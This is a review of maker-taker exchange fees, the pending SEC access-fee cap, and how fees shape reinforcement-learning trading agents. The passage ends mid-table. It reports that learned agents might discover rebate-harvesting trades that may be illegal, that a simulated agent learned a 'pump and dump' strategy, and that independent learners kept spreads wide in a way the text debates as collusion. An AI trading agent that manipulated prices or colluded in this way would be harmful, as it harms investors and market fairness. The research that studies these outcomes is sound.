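
true spread = quoted spread + 2 × taker fee

Exchanges return most of this money to traders. In 2012, Nasdaq collected $976 million in fees, paid out $854 million in rebates and kept $122 million.

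### Why quotes can cancel out the split

Angel, Harris and Spatt (2010), in *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, argue that in a competitive market the split of fees between maker and taker doesn't change what anyone pays overall. Market makers care about the price they receive after the rebate, so if the exchange raises the rebate, competition forces them to quote better prices. Takers get a better quote but pay a higher fee.

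Here is the same trade with and without a rebate, in cents per share. The exchange keeps 0.07 cents either way.

| | No rebate | Rebate of 0.23 |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Seller's quote | 1,002.23 | 1,002.00 |
| Taker fee | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Buyer pays | 1,002.30 | 1,002.30 |
| Seller receives | 1,002.23 | 1,002.23 |
| Quoted spread | 2.46 | 2.00 |

Only the quote and the quoted spread differ. Angel and colleagues compare this to an online shop that advertises a low price and recovers the difference through shipping charges. The spread looks narrower, and traders find it harder to see what they are paying.

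Colliard and Foucault reached the same conclusion in a formal model that doesn't assume perfect competition. Each investor can either post an order and wait or accept an order already in the book. If the exchange raises the taker fee and the rebate together, waiting becomes more attractive at the old quotes. More investors then post orders, which makes each order less likely to trade. Makers therefore improve their prices to attract takers, until the better prices offset the increase in the rebate.

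In Colliard and Foucault's model, a lower total fee can leave investors worse off because fewer trades happen. A maker can choose a modest price that anyone on the other side would accept, or a greedier one that only impatient traders would accept. If the next arrival is on the other side half the time and 60% of traders are patient, the modest price has a 50% chance of trading and the greedier one 20%. A lower total fee leaves more to gain from each completed trade, which can lead makers to choose the greedier price.

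### When the tick gets in the way

The seller's quote without a rebate was 1,002.23 cents, which isn't a permitted price if the tick is one cent. Colliard and Foucault avoid this problem by setting the tick to zero. Foucault, Kadan and Kandel (2013), in *Liquidity Cycles and Make/Take Fees in Electronic Markets*, model a market with a fixed tick, where the split does matter.

If a heavily traded share has a bid of $10.00 and an offer of $10.01, its spread is already as narrow as the tick allows. A seller at $10.01 earns half a cent relative to the mid-price. If the exchange then introduces the 0.23-cent rebate and raises the taker fee from 0.07 to 0.30 cents, the seller earns 0.73 cents. The seller might be willing to accept less, but the next price down is $10.00, where it would lose 0.27 cents even after the rebate, so the quote stays at $10.01. The taker's cost relative to the mid-price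 rises from 0.57 to 0.80 cents, and the extra 0.23 cents goes to the maker.

When the tick size keeps market makers from competing on price, they compete on quantity. Angel and colleagues expect them to offer more shares at exchanges that pay rebates, to improve their chances of trading. They lose more to better-informed traders on these larger orders, and the losses offset the rebate. On this account, a rebate narrows the quoted spread when the tick leaves room and adds depth when it doesn't.

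Foucault and colleagues give another reason for an exchange to choose the split between maker and taker fees carefully. In their model, traders decide how closely to watch the market, and watching takes effort. If makers are slow to replace orders that have traded, takers often have nothing to trade against, and the exchange can increase the number of trades by paying makers to react sooner. If takers are the slower side, the exchange does better to favour them. Activity on each side also encourages the other, because traders have more reason to watch a market where opportunities come up often.

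### Inverted exchanges and the broker's choice

Some exchanges, called inverted or taker-maker exchanges, reverse the scheme by charging the maker a fee and paying the taker a rebate. Suppose one charges makers 0.25 cents a share and pays takers 0.20 cents. Both exchanges below show the same offer of $10.02, and the amounts are in cents per share.

| | Maker-taker exchange | Inverted exchange |
|:---|---:|---:|
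| Buyer pays after fees | 1,002.30 | 1,001.80 |
| Seller receives after fees | 1,002.23 | 1,001.75 |
| Exchange keeps | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The seller on the inverted exchange effectively offers a price about half a cent better than the tick size allows on the other exchange. A buyer who considers fees will go to the inverted exchange first.

This hurts sellers on the maker-taker exchange. Suppose sellers offer 300 shares on the inverted exchange and 500 on the maker-taker exchange. An ordinary buyer who wants 200 shares gets them all on the inverted exchange, while a buyer who knows that the price is about to rise takes all 800. The sellers on the maker-taker exchange therefore seldom trade with the ordinary buyer and nearly always trade with the informed one. Part of their rebate compensates them for being last in line. Angel and colleagues describe the same pattern between exchanges that charge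 takers and venues that don't.

Many investors never see these fees, because their broker pays the fees, keeps the rebates and charges a flat commission, such as $9.99 a trade. The broker therefore has a financial interest in where it sends the order. With the fees above, it earns 23 cents per 100 shares if a customer's limit order trades on the maker-taker exchange and pays 25 cents if it trades on the inverted one, a difference of 48 cents. But the customer waits longer on the maker-taker exchange and may not trade at all. If the price then rises by two cents, a customer who still wants to buy pays $2.00 more for 100 shares.

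TD Ameritrade, an online broker, earned $236 million in its 2013 financial year from rebates and dealers' payments for customers' orders. *Subsidizing Liquidity*, by Malinova and Park, cites an industry estimate by Woodbine Associates that brokers' conflict of interest over fees costs investors $5 billion a year.

Angel and colleagues wanted American regulators either to make brokers pass all fees and rebates on to their customers or to abolish taker fees. They expected maker-taker exchanges to switch quickly to a simple transaction fee if customers paid the fees themselves.

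### A test in Toronto

The Toronto Stock Exchange introduced a maker-taker fee on 1 October 2005 for only some of its shares, which gave Malinova and Park a good test of the offsetting argument. Before then, takers paid 2 basis points of each trade's value and makers paid nothing. Shares also listed on the American exchanges Nasdaq or AMEX moved to a taker fee of 40 cents and a maker rebate of 27.5 cents per 100 shares. Other shares stayed on the old system, with a taker fee of about 1.8 basis points.

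Under the new scheme, the exchange kept 12.5 cents per 100 shares whatever the share price. That equals 1.8 basis points at a share price of $6.875, so the total fee rose for cheaper stocks and fell for more expensive ones. For 22 stocks priced fairly close to that level, the total hardly changed on average, so any effect should have come from how the fee was split between makers and takers.

Malinova and Park paired each of 65 affected shares with a similar one outside the scheme and followed them from August to November. The table shows their estimated effects in basis points. Price impact is how far the mid-price moves in the trade's direction over the next five minutes, and it measures the maker's adverse selection.

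| Total fee | Shares | Spread before fees | Spread plus taker fees | Price impact | Makers' revenue with rebates |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fell | 20 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.7 | +2.4 |
| About the same | 22 | −11.0 | −1.5 | −11.1 | +9.2 |
| Rose | 23 | −19.0 | +13.3 | −9.1 | +14.8 |

In the 22 shares where only the split changed, the spread narrowed by 11 basis points, but higher taker fees offset nearly all of the saving. The remaining 1.5 basis points are too small to distinguish from chance. The average quoted spread in these shares was about three and a half cents, wide enough for quotes to adjust, and they did so much as the theory predicts.

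The estimated change in takers' costs has a margin of error of about 11 basis points either way, in shares whose quoted spread averaged 52 basis points. The test is therefore too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain or loss for takers. Takers' costs seem to have risen in the shares whose total fee rose, as Colliard and Foucault predict, but the evidence for that is also weak.

The fall in price impact is harder to reconcile with the offsetting argument. Traders who faced the same prices after fees should have traded as before, but retail traders in the 22 shares used more market orders and fewer limit orders. *Maker-Taker Fees and Informed Trading in a Low-Latency Limit Order Market* (Brolley and Malinova, 2012) offers an explanation based on flat commissions. A customer who pays $9.99 whatever the order type sees the narrower spread but not the higher taker fee, so market orders look cheaper.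 These customers usually know less about where the price is going than the traders already using market orders. As more of them switch to market orders, makers lose less to informed traders.

Makers kept the benefit, since their revenue rose while takers' costs did not fall. Malinova and Park found no sign that retail traders as a group paid for it, at least if brokers passed the fees on. They also note that high-frequency trading was still new in Toronto in 2005. Market makers have since had to compete harder and may have passed on more of the gain.

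### Evidence from American exchanges

American fee changes usually altered the total as well as the split, which makes them harder to interpret. Cardella, Hao and Kalcheva studied several changes made between 2008 and 2010, and Malinova and Park summarise the results. An exchange's total fee relative to its rivals' affected how much trading it attracted. Changes in the taker fee had a stronger effect than changes in the maker fee, which shouldn't happen if only the total matters. But the split did not affect quoted spreads, and it should have if the offsetting argument is right.

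In a trial from February to May 2015, Nasdaq cut the taker fee in 14 stocks from 30 cents per 100 shares to five cents and the rebate to four cents, and it lost market share in those stocks. UNSW BusinessThink's *Stock exchange rebates* describes later analysis suggesting that rebates make markets deeper but slower. The two effects are consistent, because a deeper book means a longer queue.

The experiment is a poor guide to what would happen if every exchange had to cut its rebates. Nasdaq's rivals still paid rebates, so a market maker could move its orders to another exchange and be paid as before. Under a market-wide rule, it would have to accept the lower rebate, widen its quotes or trade less.

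Supporters of rebates give more weight to market depth than to the taker fee. An analysis in Markets Media concludes that rebates significantly improve spreads and depth, and that the deeper queues on maker-taker exchanges might offset the taker fee. This is most plausible for large orders, since each share bought one tick above the best price costs an extra cent, more than three times the taker fee.

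Yagi, Hoshino and Mizuta (2020) tested maker-taker fees in a simulated market of trading programs that follow fixed rules. The fees made prices more efficient but raised the total cost of a market order, counting both the fee and the order's effect on the price. The higher cost conflicts with the Toronto result, but Toronto's real trades are better evidence on cost, because how far quotes offset the fee in the simulation depends on rules the researchers wrote. The simulation also did not test whether market makers that learn their own quotes would pass on a rebate.

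### Would a rebate keep market makers in a falling market?

*Pricing Liquidity in Electronic Markets*, a review for the British government, describes rebates as a way to attract high-frequency market makers. Attracting them helps stability only if they keep quoting when prices fall. A rebate gives them some reason to do so, since they earn it only if their orders trade.

The size of that incentive is easy to work out. Suppose a market maker earns g cents a share when it trades with an ordinary customer and loses J cents when it trades just before the price moves against it. It receives a rebate of r on every trade. If x is the share of its trades that go wrong, it breaks even when

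(1 − x) × (g + r) = x × (J − r)

which gives

x = (g + r) ÷ (g + J)

With g at one cent and a rebate of 0.23 cents, the market maker can tolerate these shares of bad trades before it starts to lose money:

| Loss on a bad trade | Without a rebate | With a rebate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 cents | 20.0% | 24.6% |
| 20 cents | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| 100 cents | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The rebate makes a useful difference in a fairly calm market but almost none in a crash, because the market maker's possible loss grows with the price move while the rebate stays the same. These figures also assume that the market maker keeps the whole rebate. If competition has already made it narrow its quotes by that amount, the rebate gives it little extra reason to stay. The taker fee is no more help in a crash, because a third of a cent won't deter someone desperate to sell a share that has fallen by a dollar.

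The crash of 6 May 2010 is consistent with this. Rebates were common on American stock exchanges by then, and many market makers withdrew anyway.

Rebates can also reward trades made only to collect them. Angel and colleagues describe a trader who posts an order to buy at a slightly better price than anyone else's, on an exchange that pays a rebate of 0.3 cents a share. The trader then sells to that order through an online broker that charges a flat commission of $9.99 and pays the taker fee itself. On 10,000 shares, the trader collects a $30 rebate and makes $20.01 after the commission. The scheme is profitable on any trade of more than 3,330 shares. Brokers told Angel and colleagues that they believed it was already happening, though it may be illegal. A learned agent might find a similar scheme by trial and error.

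Such trades would make a market look healthier than it is, because they raise volume and briefly narrow the quoted spread but add no orders that others can rely on. A market maker can also collect rebates honestly without adding much stability. If it buys and sells at the same price, it earns 0.46 cents a share from the two rebates. A one-cent fall in price while it holds the shares wipes out the rebates from more than two such round trips, so it will want to leave the market before the price falls.

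The field studies can't settle whether maker-taker fees steady a market because, like the studies of order-to-trade charges, they mostly measure spreads, depth and trading volume over a few months. Brogaard suggests smaller rebates for orders that makers can cancel quickly. This would reward makers more directly for leaving their orders in place, but these rebates too would be the same on the worst day as on any other.

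### The American fee cap

In the US, the SEC limits the taker fee, which it calls an access fee, to 30 cents per 100 shares for most stocks priced at a dollar or more. It doesn't cap the rebate, but because the fee pays for the rebate, capping the fee limits the rebate in practice.

In September 2024 the SEC voted to cut the cap to ten cents per 100 shares and to halve the tick to half a cent for certain shares. The changes are related because a fee too large in relation to the tick distorts prices, according to SEC reasoning quoted in SIFMA's *Request for Immediate Extension of Tick Size and Access Fee Compliance Dates* (2026), a letter from a securities industry association. Suppose one exchange offers a share at $10.010 and charges takers 0.30 cents, while an inverted exchange offers it at $10.015 and pays them 0.20 cents. The first price looks half a cent better, but a buyer pays $10.013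 on either exchange.

Neither change has taken effect. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) sets out the delays:

| Date | Event |
|:---|:---|
| September 2024 | SEC adopts the ten-cent cap and the half-cent tick |
| December 2024 | SEC suspends both while a court considers challenges to them |
| October 2025 | The court rejects the challenges; SEC delays both until November 2026 |
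| February 2026 | MEMX, an exchange, asks for a softer version |
| June 2026 | SEC delays both until the first business day of November 2027 |

MEMX wanted a cap of 15 cents for shares with the new half-cent tick and no cut in the cap for those that would keep the one-cent tick. The SEC took no position on that request when it ordered the latest delay. It said it ordered the delay because firms already had too many other system changes to make in 2026.

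If the cut takes effect and an exchange still keeps seven cents per 100 shares, its rebate will fall from 23 cents to three. If the offsetting argument is right, quoted spreads will widen by up to 0.4 cents a share where the tick allows, and takers will pay the same overall. In shares whose spread is stuck at one tick, takers should save 0.2 cents a share, and makers should offer less depth. Both predictions will be hard to check if the tick changes on the same day, because a smaller tick also tends to narrow spreads and distribute depth over more prices.

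The new cap may never apply in its present form. On the day of the latest delay, SEC chairman Paul Atkins told staff to review both the cap and the tick by the end of 2026 (Atkins, *Statement Regarding Minimum Pricing Increments And Access Fee Caps*, 2026). Two months earlier, the head of the SEC's trading and markets division had asked the industry what level the cap should be (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Trading and Markets Chief Speaks to Securities Traders Association*, 2026).

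The SEC also proposed in June to abolish the trade-through rule, which requires trading venues to have procedures that prevent trades at a worse price than another exchange's best displayed quote. The rule is a large part of the case for a cap, because if traders can't ignore an exchange that shows the best price, that exchange can charge them a high access fee. Without the rule, brokers could more easily avoid an expensive exchange, though they would still have a duty to get their customers a good overall result.

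Abolishing the rule could also reduce message traffic. The SEC believes the rule has encouraged new exchanges to open and has split up trading, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026). Khomyn and Putniņš found that order-to-trade ratios rise with the number of exchanges. But Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) reports that the SEC doesn't expect any existing exchanges to close, so a large fall in messages seems unlikely.

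In October 2026 Jamie Selway, the SEC's trading director, said a decision on the trade-through rule would probably come in the first quarter of 2027. Gayed reports that Selway also expects staff to make their recommendations on the fee cap and the tick at the same time.

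## When does a charge change what a learned agent does?

A charge changes a learned agent's behaviour if the fee is part of the agent's reward, the agent can observe what the fee depends on, it has trained under the fee, and the payment comes soon enough for training to link it to the action. A flat fee on each message can meet all four conditions quite easily. A monthly charge on the order-to-trade ratio meets them only if the firm running the agent does some extra work. The evidence on trained agents comes from simulations and replays of past market data, and covers fees on trades, not on messages.

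### How a fee changes the decision to cancel

A market maker with an order in the book can leave it there or cancel it. Let V be the expected value of leaving it, which is the gain if an ordinary customer trades with it minus the loss if a better-informed trader does, each weighted by its probability. Cancelling is worth zero, so without a fee the agent should cancel when V is below zero. *Instantaneous order impact and high-frequency strategy optimization in limit order books* (2017) derives a similar rule for a trader who wants to buy one share, whose best strategy is to cancel a waiting buy order when the price is likely to fall.

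With a fee of c per cancellation, cancelling is worth −c, so the agent should cancel an order only when V, its expected value if left in the book, is below −c. Orders with a value between −c and zero stay in the book, although the agent expects to lose money on them.

Suppose an agent is bidding for 100 shares and has one last chance to cancel before the next trade. It gains $1.00 if an ordinary customer sells to it and loses $4.00 if an informed trader does.

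| Orders waiting in the book | Chance of an ordinary trade | Chance of an informed trade | V | No fee | Fee of 10 cents |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|:---|:---|
| Balanced | 30% | 5% | +$0.10 | Keep | Keep |
| Slightly more to sell than to buy | 26% | 8% | −$0.06 | Cancel | Keep |
| Far more to sell than to buy | 20% | 20% | −$0.60 | Cancel | Cancel |

The fee also affects whether the agent posts the order at all. Say that when it posts, there is a 50% chance that the book will be balanced at the moment of decision, a 30% chance of the second case and a 20% chance of the third. Without a fee, the order is worth 0.5 × 10, or 5 cents, because the agent cancels in the two bad cases and loses nothing. With the 10-cent fee it is worth

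0.5 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 cents

At a fee of 16 cents the value falls to zero, and above that the agent won't post the order at this price. The fee therefore makes existing quotes last longer, but it also leads the agent to post fewer new ones.

This arithmetic is the same for a program that people wrote, but a learned agent finds the new rule by trial and error. In the second row of the table, a Q-learning agent's estimate before the fee is zero for cancelling and −6 cents for keeping the order. Once the fee starts, each cancellation moves the estimate for cancelling a tenth of the remaining way towards −10 cents. After nine cancellations in that state, the estimate is −6.1 cents and the agent begins to leave the order in place. A fast agent could reach this point within minutes.

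### How large would the fee have to be?

Kwan and Philip (2025) applied Q-learning to real order data to estimate what waiting orders are worth. They found that an order at the best bid is worth about a quarter of a tick, and that the option to cancel makes up about 19% of an order's value on average. If the quarter of a tick applies to each share and the tick is one cent, that gives:

| Size of order | Value of the order | Part that comes from the option to cancel |
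|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 shares | 2.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 100 shares | 25 cents | 4.75 cents |
| 1,000 shares | $2.50 | 47.5 cents |

A fee of about 25 cents on every new order would make the average 100-share order unprofitable. A cancellation fee can't make the average order unprofitable, because the agent can avoid the fee by never cancelling. It would then lose the 4.75 cents that the option to cancel is worth and still earn about 20 cents. If the agent kept cancelling 97% of its orders, the share that Khomyn and Putniņš reported for US stocks, a fee of 4.9 cents per cancellation would use up the option's value. Above roughly that fee, the agent would do better to leave a typical order alone than to keep cancelling as before.

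Some orders, like the one in the earlier example, are worth posting only because the agent can withdraw them, which the average does not show. Such orders are probably more common in volatile markets, so a cancellation fee would remove more quotes there.

Any fee per order also favours large orders. Five cents is a fifth of the value of a 100-share order but only 2% of the value of a 1,000-share order, so an agent has a reason to combine ten small orders into one. The benefit is smaller if the last shares in a large order are worth less than the first, which is likely because they wait longer and trade mainly when someone wants to trade a large amount.

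Kwan and Philip estimated values but did not test a fee, which would change those values. If a fee led other market makers to post fewer orders, queues would shorten and each remaining order would be more likely to trade, which would raise the break-even fee.

### The fee has to be in the reward

If the exchange bills the firm and nobody changes the reward, the agent will go on sending messages as before.

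Researchers often train trading agents without message costs. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that can place and move orders across several price levels. Its reward is the cash from its trades plus the change in the value of its inventory, minus a penalty for holding inventory. When it cancels and replaces an order, it pays no fee and loses only the order's place in the queue.

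A reward that includes "transaction costs" may still not charge for messages. Jain, Firoozye and colleagues (2025), in *An Impulse Control Approach to Market Making in a Hawkes LOB Market*, trained a market maker in a simulated order book where one event makes others more likely, as in real markets. Ten times a second, the agent could place an order at the best price, cancel one there, or do nothing. Its reward included a fee of one basis point on the value of any inventory left at the end of the five-minute session, but placing and cancelling orders was free. This fee gives the agent a reason to finish with a small inventory, but no direct reason to cancel fewer orders.

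A charge changes what a learned agent does only if the firm builds it into the agent's reward or limits the agent's messages. The firm can subtract the exchange's fee from the reward at the actual rate, or at a higher rate to be safe. It can also put a limiter between the agent and the exchange that blocks messages above a set number. A limiter works even if the agent has never trained with a fee, but it may stop the agent from withdrawing a quote in a falling market.

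In an early study, *Deep reinforcement learning for the optimal placement of cryptocurrency limit orders*, Schnaubelt (2020) trained agents with trading fees deducted from their reward. Each agent had to buy or sell a fixed amount of cryptocurrency in four one-minute steps. It chose a limit price at each step, and a market order completed whatever was left at the end. The simulation replayed 18 months of data from three exchanges and applied each exchange's maker and taker fees.

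The best agent paid 21.0 basis points to sell 20 bitcoins on Coinbase, compared with 34.6 for a single market order. Lower fees accounted for 11.4 of the 13.7 basis points saved, because the agent traded 38% of the volume through waiting limit orders. Coinbase charged no fee on those orders and 30 basis points on market orders.

Schnaubelt did not train an agent without fees for comparison, and such an agent might also have used many limit orders because they save the spread. A comparison between exchanges gives some indication of whether the fees mattered. The simple rule in this table places one limit order at the best price, waits, and sends a market order at the end for any part still unfilled.

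| Exchange | Saving from a limit order (basis points) | Volume in limit orders, simple rule | Volume in limit orders, learned agent |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| BitFinex | 10 | 47.3% | 48.6% |
| Kraken | 10 | 44.5% | 46.6% |
| Coinbase | 30 | 31.8% | 38.0% |

The learned agent gained most over the simple rule on Coinbase, where avoiding the taker fee saved the most. This held for sales of 10 and 50 bitcoins. The pattern is consistent with the agent doing more to avoid a larger fee, but the exchanges also differed in depth and trading activity, which could explain some of the difference in gains.

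### The agent has to see what the fee depends on

A flat message fee depends only on what the agent does, so it needs no extra information. An order-to-trade charge depends on everything the trader has done since the period began. One more order adds the fee f to the bill only if the trader ends the period above its allowance of R orders per trade. If the chance of that is q, then

expected cost of one more order = q × f

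expected saving from one more trade = q × f × R

With f at 0.05, R at 70 and q at 40%, an extra order costs 0.02 and an extra trade saves 1.40. To estimate q, the agent needs the running counts of orders and trades and the time left in the period.

Without those counts, the agent can't tell whether a message is free or expensive. If the market looks the same on two afternoons, the agent will act the same way on both, even if it is far below its allowance on one and far above it on the other. If it is above the allowance a fifth of the time, it will learn to treat every message as if it cost about 0.01, which is too much on most days and too little on the days when the charge applies.

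The inputs to the agent trained by Cheridito and Weiss include recent order flow, its inventory and the queue position of each of its orders, but not how many orders it has sent or how many have traded. Adding these two counts would fix the omission for a single agent.

The problem is harder where an exchange adds up a whole firm's orders, as in Milan and India. An agent that trades one company's shares then needs the firm's totals and some idea of what the firm's other programs will do before the period ends. If the firm splits the bill equally among ten agents, each one bears only a tenth of the cost of its own extra messages, so it has too little reason to send fewer.

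Jain and colleagues show that an agent can do badly without information it needs. Its annualised Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability, was 31.5 in the main version of the simulation and fell to −20.2 when they removed its estimates of which kinds of event were likely to come next. When they removed the position of its orders in the queue, the agent learned a "pump and dump" strategy, trading to move the price and then unwinding its position, instead of making a market. These tests removed information about the market rather than about a fee, so they only suggest what might happen if an agent couldn't see its order counts.

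### The agent has to train under the fee

A frozen agent keeps quoting as it learned to, so a new fee lowers its profit but not its message count. Jain and colleagues raised the fee on closing inventory and got these results for two versions of the simulation, which differ in how long one event goes on influencing later ones:

| Fee (basis points) | Sharpe ratio, short memory | Sharpe ratio, long memory |
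|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 | −5.7 | −25.2 |
| 8 | −19.5 | −107.1 |

The agent lost money when it could have earned zero by doing nothing. A well-adapted agent would have quoted more cautiously or stopped. Either this agent kept trading the way it had learned to under a lower fee, or further training failed to teach it to stop. On a real exchange, it would have kept sending messages until someone at the firm noticed the losses.

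*Reinforcement Learning for Execution under Dynamic Fees in a Closed-Loop DEX Simulator* (Wang, 2026) offers a better test because it compares agents that trained under different fee rules. It simulates a decentralised exchange, where people trade with pools of assets at prices set by a formula instead of through an order book. Each agent had to buy 50 units from two pools within 50 minutes. Fees changed every minute in one version of the market and stayed constant in another. The agents could see the current fees in both versions.

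Wang compared the agent with a carefully tuned rule that weighed the cost of buying now against the cost of waiting. Over 1,000 new simulated sessions with changing fees, the agent paid 13.3 basis points less than the rule. An agent trained in a market with constant fees did no better than the rule in that market. It also had no advantage when Wang moved it to a market with changing fees, even though it received the fees as input. Training at only one fee level doesn't teach an agent how to respond to other levels.

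An agent trained under many fee levels, with the current fee among its inputs, could presumably respond to a new level within that range even after its developers stop training it. A firm that expects a new charge could train its agent this way in advance.

The agent in Wang's simulation learned to buy when fees were low, but this explains only part of its advantage. In one breakdown, lower fees saved 4.3 basis points and better prices saved 11.1. A pool's fee in this simulation tends to fall when its price is low compared with the outside market, so an agent looking for low prices will also find low fees.

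When Wang had the agent trade after the other traders in each minute instead of before them, the frozen agent's advantage shrank from 13.6 to 4.1 basis points. Re-adaptation, meaning further training after a rule has changed, brought it back to 13.3. The first weeks of a new charge may therefore be a poor guide to its lasting effect if firms retrain their agents later.

Training under a fee can also go wrong. A simpler Q-learning agent in the same study learned to wait forever. Its estimates for all actions started at zero, and those for buying turned negative because each purchase cost money. Waiting cost nothing at first and led to later states where untried actions were still estimated at zero, so it always looked better than buying, even though it led to a penalty at the end. Wang solved this by training the agent on the total cost it paid over the rest of each session instead of on its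 own estimates.

Jain and colleagues had a similar problem with another method. The part of the program that controlled when to act soon learned never to act, so they had to freeze it for the first 50 rounds of training while the other parts learned.

A message fee could push a market-making agent to stop posting orders, because each order would have a certain cost now and an uncertain gain later. If the agent did stop, the exchange might conclude that its fee had made market making unprofitable, when in fact the training had failed.

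### The payment has to come soon enough

A discount factor makes later payments count for less. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives a payment 1,000 steps away a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so a $1,500 charge counts for about six cents. If the agent acts once a second, 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes.

| When the payment comes, at one action a second | Weight with a factor of 0.99 | Weight with a factor of 0.9999 |
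|:---|---:|---:|
| After 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| After 1,000 steps | 0.00004 | 0.90 |
| At the end of a trading day (23,400 steps) | Practically zero | 0.10 |
| At the end of a month (468,000 steps) | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Some agents don't discount at all. Schnaubelt and Wang both used a discount factor of 1, which is practical when a task ends after four or 50 steps. Over a month of trading, a factor of 1 would give the charge its full weight, but the agent would have trouble working out which of its actions caused the charge.

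Suppose an agent's daily profit typically varies by $1,000 for reasons unrelated to its message count, and each extra order adds five cents to its bill. To detect the effect of one extra order a day by comparing daily totals, the agent would need hundreds of millions of days. If it cut its orders by 10,000 a day, it would save $500 a day, which it could detect within a few weeks. An agent can therefore learn from a delayed charge to send fewer messages overall long before it learns which messages to drop. Learning is harder still for an agent that keeps training during live trading, because its behaviour changes many times in a month and one bill covers all the versions.

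Developers can include the charge in the agent's reward earlier. Cheridito and Weiss faced the same problem with inventory, whose gains and losses would otherwise reach the reward only at the end of the session, which they warn would give the agent "delayed and sparse feedback". They therefore added the change in the inventory's value to the reward at every step. These additions cancel out over the whole session, so the best strategy stays the same, but the agent finds it sooner.

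A firm could treat an order-to-trade charge the same way. After each step, it would calculate the bill as if the period had just ended and subtract the change since the previous step from the reward. With 80,000 orders, 1,000 trades, a permitted ratio of 70 and a fee of 0.05, the bill so far is 500. The next order raises it by 0.05, and the next trade lowers it by 3.50. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final charge. The agent gets immediate feedback, provided it can also see the order and trade counts.

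The firm has a financial reason to do this if the charge is large, but little if it is capped at €1,000 a day. An exchange that doesn't want to depend on the firm's programmers can charge for each message as it arrives.

### Language models

A language model needs no training under the fee if its instructions describe the fee, but the other conditions still apply in a different form. The instructions must make clear that profit is measured after fees, and for a ratio charge the model also needs running totals of its orders and trades. A delay in billing may matter less, because the model can read that today's orders affect the bill at the end of the month, though it may still not trade accordingly.

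Message charges would seldom affect a model that makes a decision every few minutes, since it sends few orders. Fees on trades matter much more. An account of $10,000 that trades its full value twenty times a day, at a taker fee of 0.05%, pays $100 a day. The model would have to earn 1% a day before fees to break even.

A model that trades through a retail broker with a flat commission may never be charged the exchange's fee. Like the retail customers in Toronto, it would then trade at a narrower spread without being charged the higher taker fee behind it.

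## Do maker-taker fees stop learning market makers from keeping spreads wide?

A large enough maker rebate can lead learning market makers to narrow their quotes, but one that is too small can leave quotes wide and customers paying more than before. Han (2022), in *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?*, found both outcomes in simulations of two market makers that learned independently. There has been no comparable test in a real market.

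### How independent learners end up with wide spreads

Two learning market makers can settle on wide quotes without communicating. Han (2022) shows this in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, using a model with two makers who each set their quote at either a narrow or a wide distance from the mid-price. One customer arrives every period and buys at the better quote, and the makers split the trade if they tie.

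| Quotes to choose from | Both wide | One narrow, one wide | Both narrow |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| 0.10 or 0.80 | 0.40 each | 0.10 and 0 | 0.05 each |
| 0.41 or 0.80 | 0.40 each | 0.41 and 0 | 0.205 each |

In the first row, a maker that undercuts its rival by offering a better price earns 0.10 instead of 0.40. If both makers start by choosing at random, the wide quote earns 0.20 on average and the narrow one 0.075, so both learn to quote wide.

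In the second row, undercutting always earns slightly more. Quoting narrow is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, where no maker can gain by changing only its own choice. But Han found that the learners might not reach it if they favoured the wide quote at first. Undercutting earns only 0.01 more than sharing the wide quote, which a learner can easily miss, and the gain disappears once the rival follows.

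### Is this collusion?

Human market makers have also kept spreads wide. In 1994, Han recounts, the economists Christie and Schultz reported that Nasdaq's market makers avoided prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. Some dealers began using odd eighths as soon as newspapers covered the finding. Brokerage firms later paid about $900 million to settle a lawsuit by investors, without admitting wrongdoing.

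To establish collusion, courts usually look for communication between the parties, and in the Nasdaq case the press had reported harassment of dealers who undercut the others. Two programs that learn separately leave no such evidence. Economists usually also require that anyone who undercuts be punished. Han's simplest learners had no memory and so couldn't punish, which is why Han calls the result "cooperation" rather than collusion.

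Others doubt that the learners are cooperating at all. Lillo and Macrì (2024), in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, report no consensus on whether algorithmic collusion emerges naturally, and cite research that attributes apparent collusion to poor exploration by unsophisticated algorithms. If makers keep spreads wide because they expect retaliation for narrowing them, a rebate has to outweigh that retaliation. If they have not tried narrow quotes often enough, better training could narrow spreads without any fee.

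A wide spread may also arise under competition. Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, prove that in their model the competitive spread grows in proportion to volatility, so all market makers widen their quotes on a volatile day without coordinating. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt*, also warn that a wide spread doesn't prove strategic behaviour.

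This complicates the search for a legal test. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed a test that would detect collusion from data, in place of the evidence of communication used in existing law. Onger and Foscari argue that such tests need to control for volatility, which is hard when volatility has to be estimated.

### Han's fee experiment

In each period of Han's fee simulation, two Q-learning market makers each chose to quote one, two, three or four ticks from the mid-price, separately for buying and selling. Each maker placed 20 orders on each side, 70% of them at the chosen distance and 10% at each of the other three. Customers sent fewer market orders when quotes were further from the mid-price, and those orders traded at the best prices first.

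For each order that traded, a maker's reward included the order's distance from the mid-price plus the rebate, and a penalty for changes in inventory was subtracted. The maker could observe the average spread in the book but not its rival's actions or profits. The rebate entered the reward immediately, without the delay that makes a monthly charge hard to learn from.

Han trained 20 pairs of makers in each setting and stopped once their preferred actions had not changed for 100,000 periods. Whenever there was a rebate, the taker fee was 0.05 ticks higher. Han reports what the maker received per order, and the quotes and the taker's cost can be calculated from that. All prices in this table are averages in ticks for one side of the market.

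| Discount factor | Rebate | Quote's distance from mid-price | Maker receives | Taker pays | Orders filled per maker |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
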